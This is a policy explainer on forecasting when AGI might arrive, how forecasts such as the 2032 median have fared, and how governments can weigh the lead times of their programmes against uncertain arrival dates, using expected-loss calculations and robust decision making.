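# Can governments plan for advanced AI by 2032? What officials expect, why they may fail to picture it, and how forecasts reach policy

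## What a forecast for 2032 says, and what planning for it means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that would match human ability across all or nearly all intellectual domains. Superintelligence would far surpass people in all of them. Several companies are trying to build one or both, starting from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Around 2020, forecasters mostly expected AGI around the middle of the century. Many now expect it in the 2030s, and 2032 comes up often. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2032 as the median answer in a survey of US national security practitioners. From December 2026, that is a little over five years away, and many laws and public programmes take longer than that to get from first proposal to working in practice.

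The abilities of frontier models have changed a good deal within 2026 alone. On 5 February, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within minutes of each other, and OpenAI called its own the first that was "instrumental in creating itself", according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Language models also wrote most of the prose of that study, which comes from the research organisation RAND. Its human authors set the outlines and removed the mistakes, including citations of papers that did not exist. On 8 May METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete on its own, added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its benchmark. The model succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. Less than three weeks earlier, the best figure had been an hour and a half, according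 to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since.

### Several thresholds under one name

Whether such systems are close to AGI depends on the definition of AGI, and definitions differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. OpenAI defines it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, which arguably includes manual labour. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes testing for them with the cognitive tests that psychologists give to people. Older definitions vary just as much. *Stop treating 'AGI'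 as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists definitions from as early as 1997, when Mark Gubrud wrote of systems that could replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. Definitions of superintelligence are fewer and even vaguer.

Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, sort the thresholds for AGI by the work a machine would have to do. The narrowest is AI research, and a machine that is good at it could speed up later progress. The next covers the desk work of all science, which includes reading the literature, forming hypotheses, planning experiments and interpreting results. The third covers all cognitive work, including the many office tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge. The most demanding threshold adds physical work. Negele and colleagues think AI may well cross these in roughly that order, and they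 expect experts to keep disagreeing about whether AGI has arrived until AI is broadly superhuman. Two people who agree on the facts can therefore expect AGI in different years, such as 2030 and 2045, because they have different thresholds in mind.

Forecast dates depend heavily on how the question defines advanced AI. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but the median date for the "full automation of labor" was 2116. Sarma and colleagues take the later date to include economic deployment as well as capability, but deployment alone can't easily explain a 69-year gap. They also report that wording can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same, and Negele and colleagues warn that AI researchers answer such questions inconsistently. Forecasts for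 the same year can also describe different kinds of AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has given 2032 as his median for AI that learns on the job as easily as a human in any white-collar role, while the security practitioners who arrived at 2032 had in mind human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains.

Some people would drop the term for this reason, including a few of those practitioners, one of whom wrote that AGI and superintelligence are not useful constructs for policy. The philosopher Toby Ord defends it in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). He compares its users to hikers below a cloud-covered mountaintop, who can't say at which step they will enter the cloud but are right to bring a rope. The term is most useful when AGI is far off and loses its usefulness as AGI gets closer, which Ord thinks is already happening. In February 2026, *Nature* published an argument that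 existing frontier models count as AGI.

A government would probably do better to pick the threshold that matters to the decision at hand. Sarma and colleagues suggest something similar, arguing that safety and security measures should follow what models can do, while workforce policy can wait until effects appear in the labour market. A security agency and a labour ministry could then accept the same forecast but plan for different dates.

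### What a median leaves out

A timeline, as forecasters use the word, is a spread of probability over years. Someone who gives a single date has usually picked the median, the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. An invented forecaster may make this plainer. She has 100 chances to hand out, and she places them like this:

| When AGI arrives | Chances out of 100 | Running total |
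|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 15 | 15 |
| 2029–2030 | 18 | 33 |
| 2031–2032 | 17 | 50 |
| 2033–2036 | 18 | 68 |
| 2037–2044 | 14 | 82 |
| 2045–2060 | 9 | 91 |
| After 2060, or never | 9 | 100 |

Her median is 2032 because the running total reaches 50 at the end of that year. The other 50 chances lie beyond it, so she thinks AGI is as likely to come after 2032 as by then. She does not expect it in 2032 in particular, since 2031 and 2032 together hold only 17 chances, slightly fewer than the two years before. If a ministry starts a programme in January 2027 that takes four years to work, the programme will take effect two years before the median but still be too late in 33 cases out of 100.

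Suppose instead that the event has not happened by the end of 2032. She gave that outcome even odds, so her forecast has not failed. If she has learnt nothing else, she removes the first three rows and rescales the remaining 50 chances so that they add up to 100. Her new median is about the end of 2040.

Real forecasts tend to have this lopsided shape, with a steep rise and a long tail. Ord describes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo considers 2028 the most likely single year, but he gives only a 27% chance that it happens by then. His median is 2030, and he gives a 10% chance that it takes more than 25 years. Ord says that a minister who is told "four years" will hear "between three and five". He thinks "no idea when" would be a better summary,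 though he admits that it understates how much information the forecast contains.

Ord thinks everyone should hold a broad spread because well-informed people still disagree, and nobody has good grounds to assume that the others are wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives scenarios for 2030 that range from progress levelling off near today's capabilities to progress speeding up dramatically.

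A published median may also rest on a condition that people leave out when they repeat it. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 2050, assuming this happens before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so an expert who held both views would put only a 40% chance on 2050 or earlier. Part of the gap between 2050 and 2032 comes from a strict definition of AGI. The system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human. Agreement could also come some time after AGI exists.

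A group's median is the middle of its members' answers. The practitioners' median is 2032, so about half of them gave that year or an earlier one as their best guess. The median doesn't measure how sure any of them was.

### How "short" came to mean a few years

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, having "short timelines" meant seeing a real chance of extremely advanced AI within ten or twenty years. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recalls the debate of that time in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), an essay in her newsletter *Rising Tide*. People with short timelines wanted to start at once on safety research, international agreement about which systems are too dangerous to build, and better security at AI companies, because such preparations could take decades. Their opponents saw no sign of very advanced AI in the next thirty years or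 so, and preferred to work on bias, surveillance and poor labour conditions. Both positions made sense, but a claim of human-level AI in the first half of the century needed a lot of defending. One 2016 post took 8,500 words to argue that the chance by 2036 was above 10%.

A forecast that falls inside that old range can now count as long. Ord's example of a long timeline is that of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median forecast for the full automation of remote work is 2045, about twenty years away. At the short end, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would come "almost certainly no later than 2030". The old policy case for waiting rested on the expectation of thirty years without human-level AI. Someone who expects it in fifteen years is now considered a sceptic, though people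 once gave that same forecast as a reason to start planning.

A commenter on Toner's essay objected that timelines have shortened only among the people she knows. Two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI might soon replace them, and they laughed. The objection has some force, and it may be the important one for government planning, since most officials also work outside AI circles. But the shift extends beyond Toner's acquaintances. The surveyed AI researchers' median forecast became 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Opinion has also moved back and forth. 80,000 Hours, in *what the hell happened with agi timelines*, describes scepticism during 2025, then a sudden belief among many experts in early 2026 that an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI that improves AI) was imminent. An official who adjusted plans to each shift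 in opinion would have changed course at least twice in about a year.

### 2032 on the public calendar

Some government terms and budget periods already include 2032. The US presidential term that runs from January 2029 to January 2033 covers the whole year, and the European Union's next long-term budget covers 2028 to 2034. If a measure takes four years to work and has to be ready at the start of 2032, governments need to decide on it by the start of 2028. That is when the new EU budget begins, and a year before the US president who would rely on the measure takes office.

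The assumptions behind a budget of this length can become outdated before it ends. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, told a conference in 2025 that when the EU negotiated its current budget, which runs to 2027, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050".

Terms of office are also a useful unit for showing how a forecast is spread over time. Forethought's essay assigns 28% of Kokotajlo's probability for AGI to the current US presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after, and 24% to everything later. The term that begins in 2029 is the most likely, but a government that prepared only for that term would ignore nearly two-thirds of the probability. Preparing for AGI under the present administration differs from preparing for it under one that takes office in 2037, because different people would be in charge and different companies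 might be leading.

### Believing, picturing, saying, acting

An official can plan for advanced AI arriving by 2032 without being sure that it will. Taking the forecast seriously can mean believing it, picturing the world it implies, endorsing it in public, or acting on it, and a leader can do any of these without doing the others.

Believing a forecast means giving each period roughly the weight the evidence supports. Ord expects many ministers, once an expert has explained how wide the uncertainty is, to settle on whichever credible date suits them. This failure is more common than outright denial. He compares these ministers to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as if it won't because the experts also consider no eruption credible.

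An official may accept the date without picturing the changes advanced AI would bring. Ord's examples of such changes are half of all people becoming permanently unemployable, or technological progress at twice its present rate. One practitioner surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues complained that the US national security establishment "does not yet feel the AGI". Experts also disagree about how large the changes would be, and the possibilities they consider call for very different preparations. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI's effect by 2040, experts gave on average a 35% chance to something on the scale of electricity, 24% to something like agriculture, and 11% to something comparable to the rise of humans.

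What leaders say is weak evidence of what they believe. Anyone who names a year for AGI risks being dismissed if that year passes without it. Ord expects this to happen in 2027 to people who talked about *AI 2027*, although *AI 2027* used that year as an illustration. A cautious minister may therefore expect AGI soon but not say so. Others may have reasons to sound more confident about AGI than they are, and several of the surveyed practitioners suspect AI companies of bending the definition to attract investment.

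Sarma and colleagues point out that two decision-makers who accept the same forecast may reasonably choose differently, because they value different outcomes, face different constraints or tolerate different risks. Officials also cannot learn much from a forecast of a 20% chance about whether a given policy would change that chance. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. So a government may believe a forecast and still have reason not to act, though inaction can also simply be a failure. In their foreword to the practitioner survey, Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, who heads the institute that ran it, write that the security community has largely reached the right conclusion about AI, but that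 this has not been enough to get its institutions to act.

Governments can also prepare for advanced AI without believing it will arrive by 2032. One survey respondent argued that work on national security capabilities can go ahead however likely people think AGI is. A government that expects AGI in 2060 could still pay for staff who can test frontier models, since its agencies already use them.

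## How accurate the forecasts offered to governments have been

Since 2022, forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve at tasks that are easy to score, such as mathematics and programming, although one of the best-known forecasts made in 2025 predicted faster progress than occurred. We have much less evidence about the accuracy of forecasts of AI's effects on jobs or economies, because the dates most of them cover have not yet arrived.

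### Four ways to arrive at a date

In an expert survey, researchers estimate the chance that something will happen by a given year, or the year by which it will have a 50% chance of having happened. The organisers combine the answers and find the year when the combined chance reaches 50%. The AI researchers' median of 2047 came from such a survey. Respondents know a lot about AI, but they are not necessarily good at forecasting.

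Forecasting panels try to correct for this by adding superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on earlier forecasting questions. The panels also ask about events that are months or a few years away, so that someone can later check the answers. When a panel gives a date for an event, that date is the median of its members' answers.

Trend extrapolation starts from a measurement, such as METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, that a model completes at a given success rate. In January 2026 the best model measured succeeded about half the time on software tasks of around five hours. Suppose someone thinks AI will transform programming once the horizon reaches 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. Getting there from five hours takes between eight and nine doublings. At METR's original estimate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon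 would reach 2,000 hours in early 2031. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's later figures, puts the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months, which would move the date to the middle of 2028. The forecast therefore changes by two and a half years depending on which part of the trend the forecaster extends, and the 2,000-hour threshold is itself arbitrary.

An explicit model adds assumptions about causes. The best-known one comes from the AI Futures Project, the group that published *AI 2027*. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. The model estimates how much "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) such a system needs, then projects when a company will have that much, taking into account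 the help AI gives to AI research.

At first the group set the requirement from METR's time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say that this had "huge weaknesses": nobody knows which horizon would amount to an Automated Coder, and people disagree strongly about whether the growth of the horizon will itself speed up. They now prefer to start from uplift, meaning how much faster engineers work with AI than without it. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5. If that gain doubles every six months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to working five times as fast, the gain has to reach 4, which takes three doublings or 18 months. (These numbers are invented, but the method is theirs.)

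Forecasts still depend heavily on the forecaster's judgement. Daniel Kokotajlo had thought an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of three years, but in April 2026 he cut this to one year because a new model had impressed him.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters to forecast threats to humanity and try to persuade one another. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which had known outcomes by the time of the institute's review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the 38 were about what AI systems would be able to do. The figures below are the probabilities each group gave to what then happened.

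| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. One such surprise is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since even a well-calibrated forecaster (one whose 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time) will see events they gave a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 cases. But both groups underestimated progress on all four questions. The same improvement in language models contributed to every result, so the questions are not four independent tests.

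The experts were more accurate on AI, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across the whole tournament. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts made a bigger difference and clearly beat the typical individual. Two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the current trend, also clearly beat the typical individual. The institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, so the success of these rules is weak evidence that extending a trend can predict when AGI will arrive.

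Governments can't yet use such a tournament to tell whose warnings about catastrophe to believe, because participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought an existential disaster was.

### The panel that followed

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began in the summer of 2025 and runs monthly surveys of AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. It also surveys members of the public for comparison. Repeating a question shows how the same people's opinions change. 264 experts and superforecasters answered both the first survey and the eighth, which ran in April and May 2026.

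Experts and superforecasters were asked more than once how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of those who answered twice stayed within one point of their first answer. The superforecasters' most common choice moved from "technology of the decade", the level of credit cards, at the start to "technology of the century" by spring.

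The superforecasters' median date for AGI was 2047, close to the experts' 2050. Both medians use the same strict definition and are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. On that condition, the experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, which shows wide uncertainty.

Their short-term forecasts fared worse. The median expert expected the time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. While the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for the Mythos preview, so most of the rise the forecasters expected over eight months had already happened. The median expert expected the horizon to reach eight hours only by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Even at METR's original, slower rate of doubling every seven months, the 80% horizon would reach eight hours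 in early 2027. The superforecasters, who were further off than the experts in 2022, gave the earlier date this time.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how AI might progress from 2025 until a company automates its own research and reaches superintelligence in 2027. When they published it, they considered 2027 the most likely year for this, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They included many numbers so that people could check their predictions.

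In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace it predicted, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The mean across individual predictions was 75%, but they consider that a worse guide. A note from July 2026 raised the overall estimate to about 75% as more data arrived. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. That range doesn't account for slower growth in computing power and staff.

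The group first moved its forecasts later. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* describes a revision that put autonomous AI research in the early 2030s and superintelligence nearer to 2034. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved the dates earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. Programming agents had improved faster than the group expected, and it now believed time horizons were doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. In August the dates moved slightly earlier again.

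The largest change came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone is harder than the Automated Coder, because it requires that a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks arrives before 2028. Kokotajlo's median for that threshold was 2030 in the forecast that Ord used to illustrate broad timelines.

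### The speed-up at Anthropic

The main reason for the November revision was a measurement by METR. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that, over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier pace. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

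The factor of two is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. It may not hold for messier work without clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic said the material could help its competitors. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

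Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out step by step why a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up for the researchers. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Capabilities depend on both computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grows at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
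2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and also experiments, which need computing power. If the two matter equally, and progress varies with the square root of each, labour has to rise by the square of two to three, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the figure has to be higher still, perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits Cotra's estimate. But the second step of the calculation squares the result of the first, which magnifies any error, and METR's lower estimates would give a much smaller result. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

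METR's finding surprised people who follow AI professionally. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Lifland and colleagues interpret the result to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their AI Futures Model. They have not settled on an explanation for the error.

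Mowshowitz was not surprised, since people inside the companies had been saying for some time that progress was speeding up. He notes that someone looking only at public models can still argue that the pace has hardly changed, but the acceleration becomes clear once Anthropic's internal models are included. An agency that watches only published benchmarks could therefore miss it. The news did reach defence readers within two weeks, when Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, wrote in Defense One that experts think superintelligence may arrive as soon as next year.

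In December 2026 an official can therefore find medians that lie more than twenty years apart:

| Forecasters | Event | Median | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in a survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 2023 |
| Experts on the institute's panel | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 | April–May 2026 |
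| Superforecasters on the panel | The same | 2047 | April–May 2026 |
| US national security practitioners | Human-level AI in all domains | 2032 | 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather have automated researchers than the best human ones | 2027 | November 2026 |

Part of the spread comes from the different events. Timing matters too, because the panel answered about six months before METR published its finding.

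### Do the dates move too much to be useful?

At the start of 2026, Lifland's median forecast for automated coding was early 2032. By November, he expected automated research, a harder milestone, in 2027. A minister could reasonably ask why anyone should base policy on a forecast that shifts by more than four years in the course of a year.

Forecasts should change when important evidence arrives, and METR's evidence was important. Repeated revisions in the same direction are more worrying, because a forecaster who can predict the next revision should make it now. In April, August and November, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier, but it had previously moved them later, so its longer record is more mixed. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt also reported slower progress than he had thought possible. He had seen fairly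 strong arguments that models might by then complete eight-hour tasks half the time. Instead, progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, without any very large jump.

The institute's panel changed its forecasts much less, but it also badly underestimated how far the time horizon would rise within weeks. So a government should not prefer a source merely because its forecasts change little.

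The revisions also matter more for some decisions than for others. A four-year programme that starts in January 2027 will end after every median the AI Futures Project has given this year for automated coding or automated research, except Lifland's original median of early 2032, so the revisions would hardly have changed the case for starting it. The difference between 2027 and 2032 is very important for a measure that a government could put in place within months, such as a pause on training larger models.

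### Forecasters with something to gain

Forecasting that powerful AI will arrive soon can help AI companies attract investment. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all. But it criticizes the prediction for being imprecise and for lacking intermediate predictions that people could check sooner, and it considers the prediction unlikely to come true. The prediction looks less far-fetched after November's revisions, but it remains untested, with the date now only months away.

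A company's public statement made progress look slower than its private one did in the one recent case where outsiders could compare the two. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

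Anthropic had a possible reason to put the speedup below two, because its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed that early warning threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. By then it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which also gave it a reason to show fast progress. A company's interests can therefore bias its statements in either direction, and an official who adds a few years to every company forecast may make some of them less accurate.

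Independent forecasters also have interests. Lifland and colleagues use the same post to call for a pause in frontier AI development, and an early date strengthens their case. They also depend on company data, as does METR. Still, the superforecasters of 2022 had no AI products to sell, and they underestimated AI the most.

### Which way the errors run

Several forecasters have said publicly that they were too cautious. On 14 January 2026 Cotra forecast that the best model would have a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, meaning it would succeed half the time on software tasks of that length. The long-run trend alone implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she had raised her figure in case the trend was speeding up. By early March a model had reached about 12 hours, up from five, though the measurement was rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026),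 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts much too conservative. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* contains a similar admission. Its author had expected time horizons to be about four times as long on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check as on METR's tasks, and now thinks they are around 20 times as long.

| Forecast | Subject | Error |
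|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | AI benchmarks and olympiad gold | Too slow, superforecasters more so |
| Tournament, 2022 | Green hydrogen and carbon capture | Too fast, experts more so |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Measurable AI progress | Too fast; the actual pace was 65–75% of the forecast |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Length of software tasks | Too slow, by her own account |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Length of software tasks | Very probably too slow; nearly reached within three weeks |
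| AI Futures Model, August 2026 | AI's effect on the pace of AI research | Too slow, if METR is right |

Most of the wrong forecasts about AI capabilities predicted progress that was too slow, even though the forecasters had quite different views about when AGI will arrive. *AI 2027* is the main exception. The capability forecasts in the table were often poor, and most of the social ones have not been scored yet, so the table doesn't support the idea that people forecast capabilities well and social effects badly.

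The tournament's climate forecasts may indicate how well people can predict AI's social effects, because they concerned how cheap and widespread a technology would become. Experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the total was 0.01 million. Superforecasters made the same mistake to a lesser degree. If AI follows this pattern, people will underestimate what it can do but overestimate how soon it changes the economy. This is a guess based on technologies that, unlike software, need new factories or pipelines to spread. The tournament's forecasts of employment in rich countries and of the share of software and information services in the US economy can't be scored until 2030.

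## Whether one can plan without knowing the date

Engineers plan flood defences without knowing how fast the sea will rise, and water agencies plan supplies without knowing how much rain will fall in 2050. They compare how long a measure takes to work with the range of dates when people might need it. A government can plan for the arrival of AGI in the same way.

### What a delay costs

Call the date on which AGI arrives T, and the date on which a measure will be ready if work starts now R. The measure is in time if T falls after R. If the government puts off the start by w years, the measure will be ready at R + w instead. The delay makes no difference if AGI arrives before R, because the measure would have been late anyway. It also makes no difference if AGI arrives after R + w, because the measure will still be in time. It does harm only if AGI arrives between those two dates. If B is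 the benefit of being ready in time, the average loss from the delay is

B × P(R < T ≤ R + w)

where P is the probability that T falls in the gap. The government should weigh this loss against what it saves by spending later and what it learns while it waits.

Of the practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 63% gave 2032 or earlier as their best guess for AGI, and 80% gave 2035 or earlier. A six-year programme that began in January 2027 would be ready at the start of 2033, in time for the remaining 37% of guesses. If it began three years later, it would be ready at the start of 2036, in time for 20%. The delay would therefore reduce the programme's chance of being ready in time by 17 percentage points, or nearly half.

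These percentages are shares of respondents, all in the United States, and are only a rough substitute for probabilities. A best guess also doesn't show how unsure the respondent was. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the median respondent was 90% confident of AGI by 2040, which leaves a 10% chance that it will come later or never.

Suppose the programme costs $100 million and being ready in time is worth $1 billion. The three-year delay then loses $170 million on average, which is more than the programme's entire cost, so no saving could justify it. If being ready is worth only $400 million, the delay loses $68 million on average. Waiting then makes sense only if the government has a better than 68% chance of learning in those three years that it should not spend the $100 million at all. With these percentages, the savings from a delay can't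 cover the expected loss once the benefit of being ready exceeds about six times the programme's cost. A delay could still be justified if the government used it to learn how to design a better programme, or that the one it had in mind would do harm.

The result also depends on whose forecast the government uses. Toby Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, and he puts the chance of it arriving within five years at about one in five. On his figures, a five-year programme that starts now has about an 80% chance of finishing in time. On the AI Futures Project's November forecast, even a one-year programme that starts in January 2027 has a 35–65% chance of finishing too late for AI that outperforms top experts.

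### Why short lead times are worth paying for

Finishing a year sooner can matter a lot. The practitioners' median guess was 2032, so at least half of them named that year or a later one. If the six-year programme took five years instead, it would be ready at the start of 2032, in time for at least half of the guesses rather than 37%. That gain of at least 13 percentage points is most of what the three-year delay loses.

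Governments can sometimes shorten a lead time with money, but often they have to do the slow parts in advance. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) list some of these for AI: recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure ways to test models and share information, and drafting legal powers that are flexible enough to use later. They expect this work to take years, and warn that a government that starts only when the risks are obvious will probably have missed its best opportunity to act.

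A short lead time also lets a government wait for more evidence. A three-year programme that starts in January 2030 will be ready at the same time as a six-year programme that starts in January 2027. But starting any given programme later still makes it less likely to be ready in time. The table gives the chances in 100 that a measure will be ready in time, based on the invented forecaster who gave AGI even odds of arriving by the end of 2032. It assumes that her chances are spread evenly within each period.

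| Time the measure takes | Begun January 2027 | Begun January 2029 | Lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 85 | 67 | 18 |
| 4 years | 67 | 50 | 17 |
| 6 years | 50 | 41 | 9 |
| 10 years | 32 | 28.5 | 3.5 |

The quick measures are the most likely to be ready in time, but a two-year delay would also hurt their chances the most, because they would otherwise have been ready before the years in which she thinks AGI most likely. The same delay matters little for the ten-year programme, which will probably be late whenever it starts. So officials who postpone a measure because it is quick are making a mistake, unless they can count on a warning.

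### Testing a plan against many futures

These calculations need probabilities, and a minister who rejects the survey will reject the result. Planners call this situation deep uncertainty: the people making a decision can't agree on how likely future events are, or on which model connects their actions to the consequences. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe a method that RAND developed for it, called robust decision making. Analysts usually make a best estimate of the future and then recommend the plan that suits it. People who dislike the plan can then argue about the estimate, and if they lose the argument, everyone may trust the estimate too much. Robust decision making starts from a plan and looks for the futures in which it fails:

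1. The people involved agree on their goals, the choices open to them and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, each time with different assumptions, and record how the plan performs.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate the failures from the successes.
4. The decision-makers weigh possible improvements against their costs, amend the plan and repeat the process until they are satisfied.

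RAND used the method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California. In 2005 the agency had planned to increase its use of groundwater by 75% and of recycled water by 600%, without considering climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 possible futures up to 2030. It failed in about 120 of them, meaning that the plan and any water shortages cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. Nearly all the failures occurred when three conditions coincided: rainfall dropped by a tenth or more, less of it soaked into the ground, and climate change reduced water imports more than expected.

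The agency then considered a version that kept the same first steps but added a review every five years, with further action if the gap between projected supply and demand passed a preset threshold. This version failed in only about 30 futures. The plan the agency eventually chose, which added more recycling and more storage of water from wet years, failed in 25. According to Lempert and colleagues, even local people who doubted climate change supported the plan, since nobody had asked them to accept a climate forecast.

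The method can also show that an argument depends on one assumption. In 2007 Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office expected the guarantee to cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 uncertain factors and found that at almost any other level of compensation, the guarantee would save money. Congress renewed the guarantee. RAND picked both examples to illustrate its own method, so they don't tell us how often it helps.

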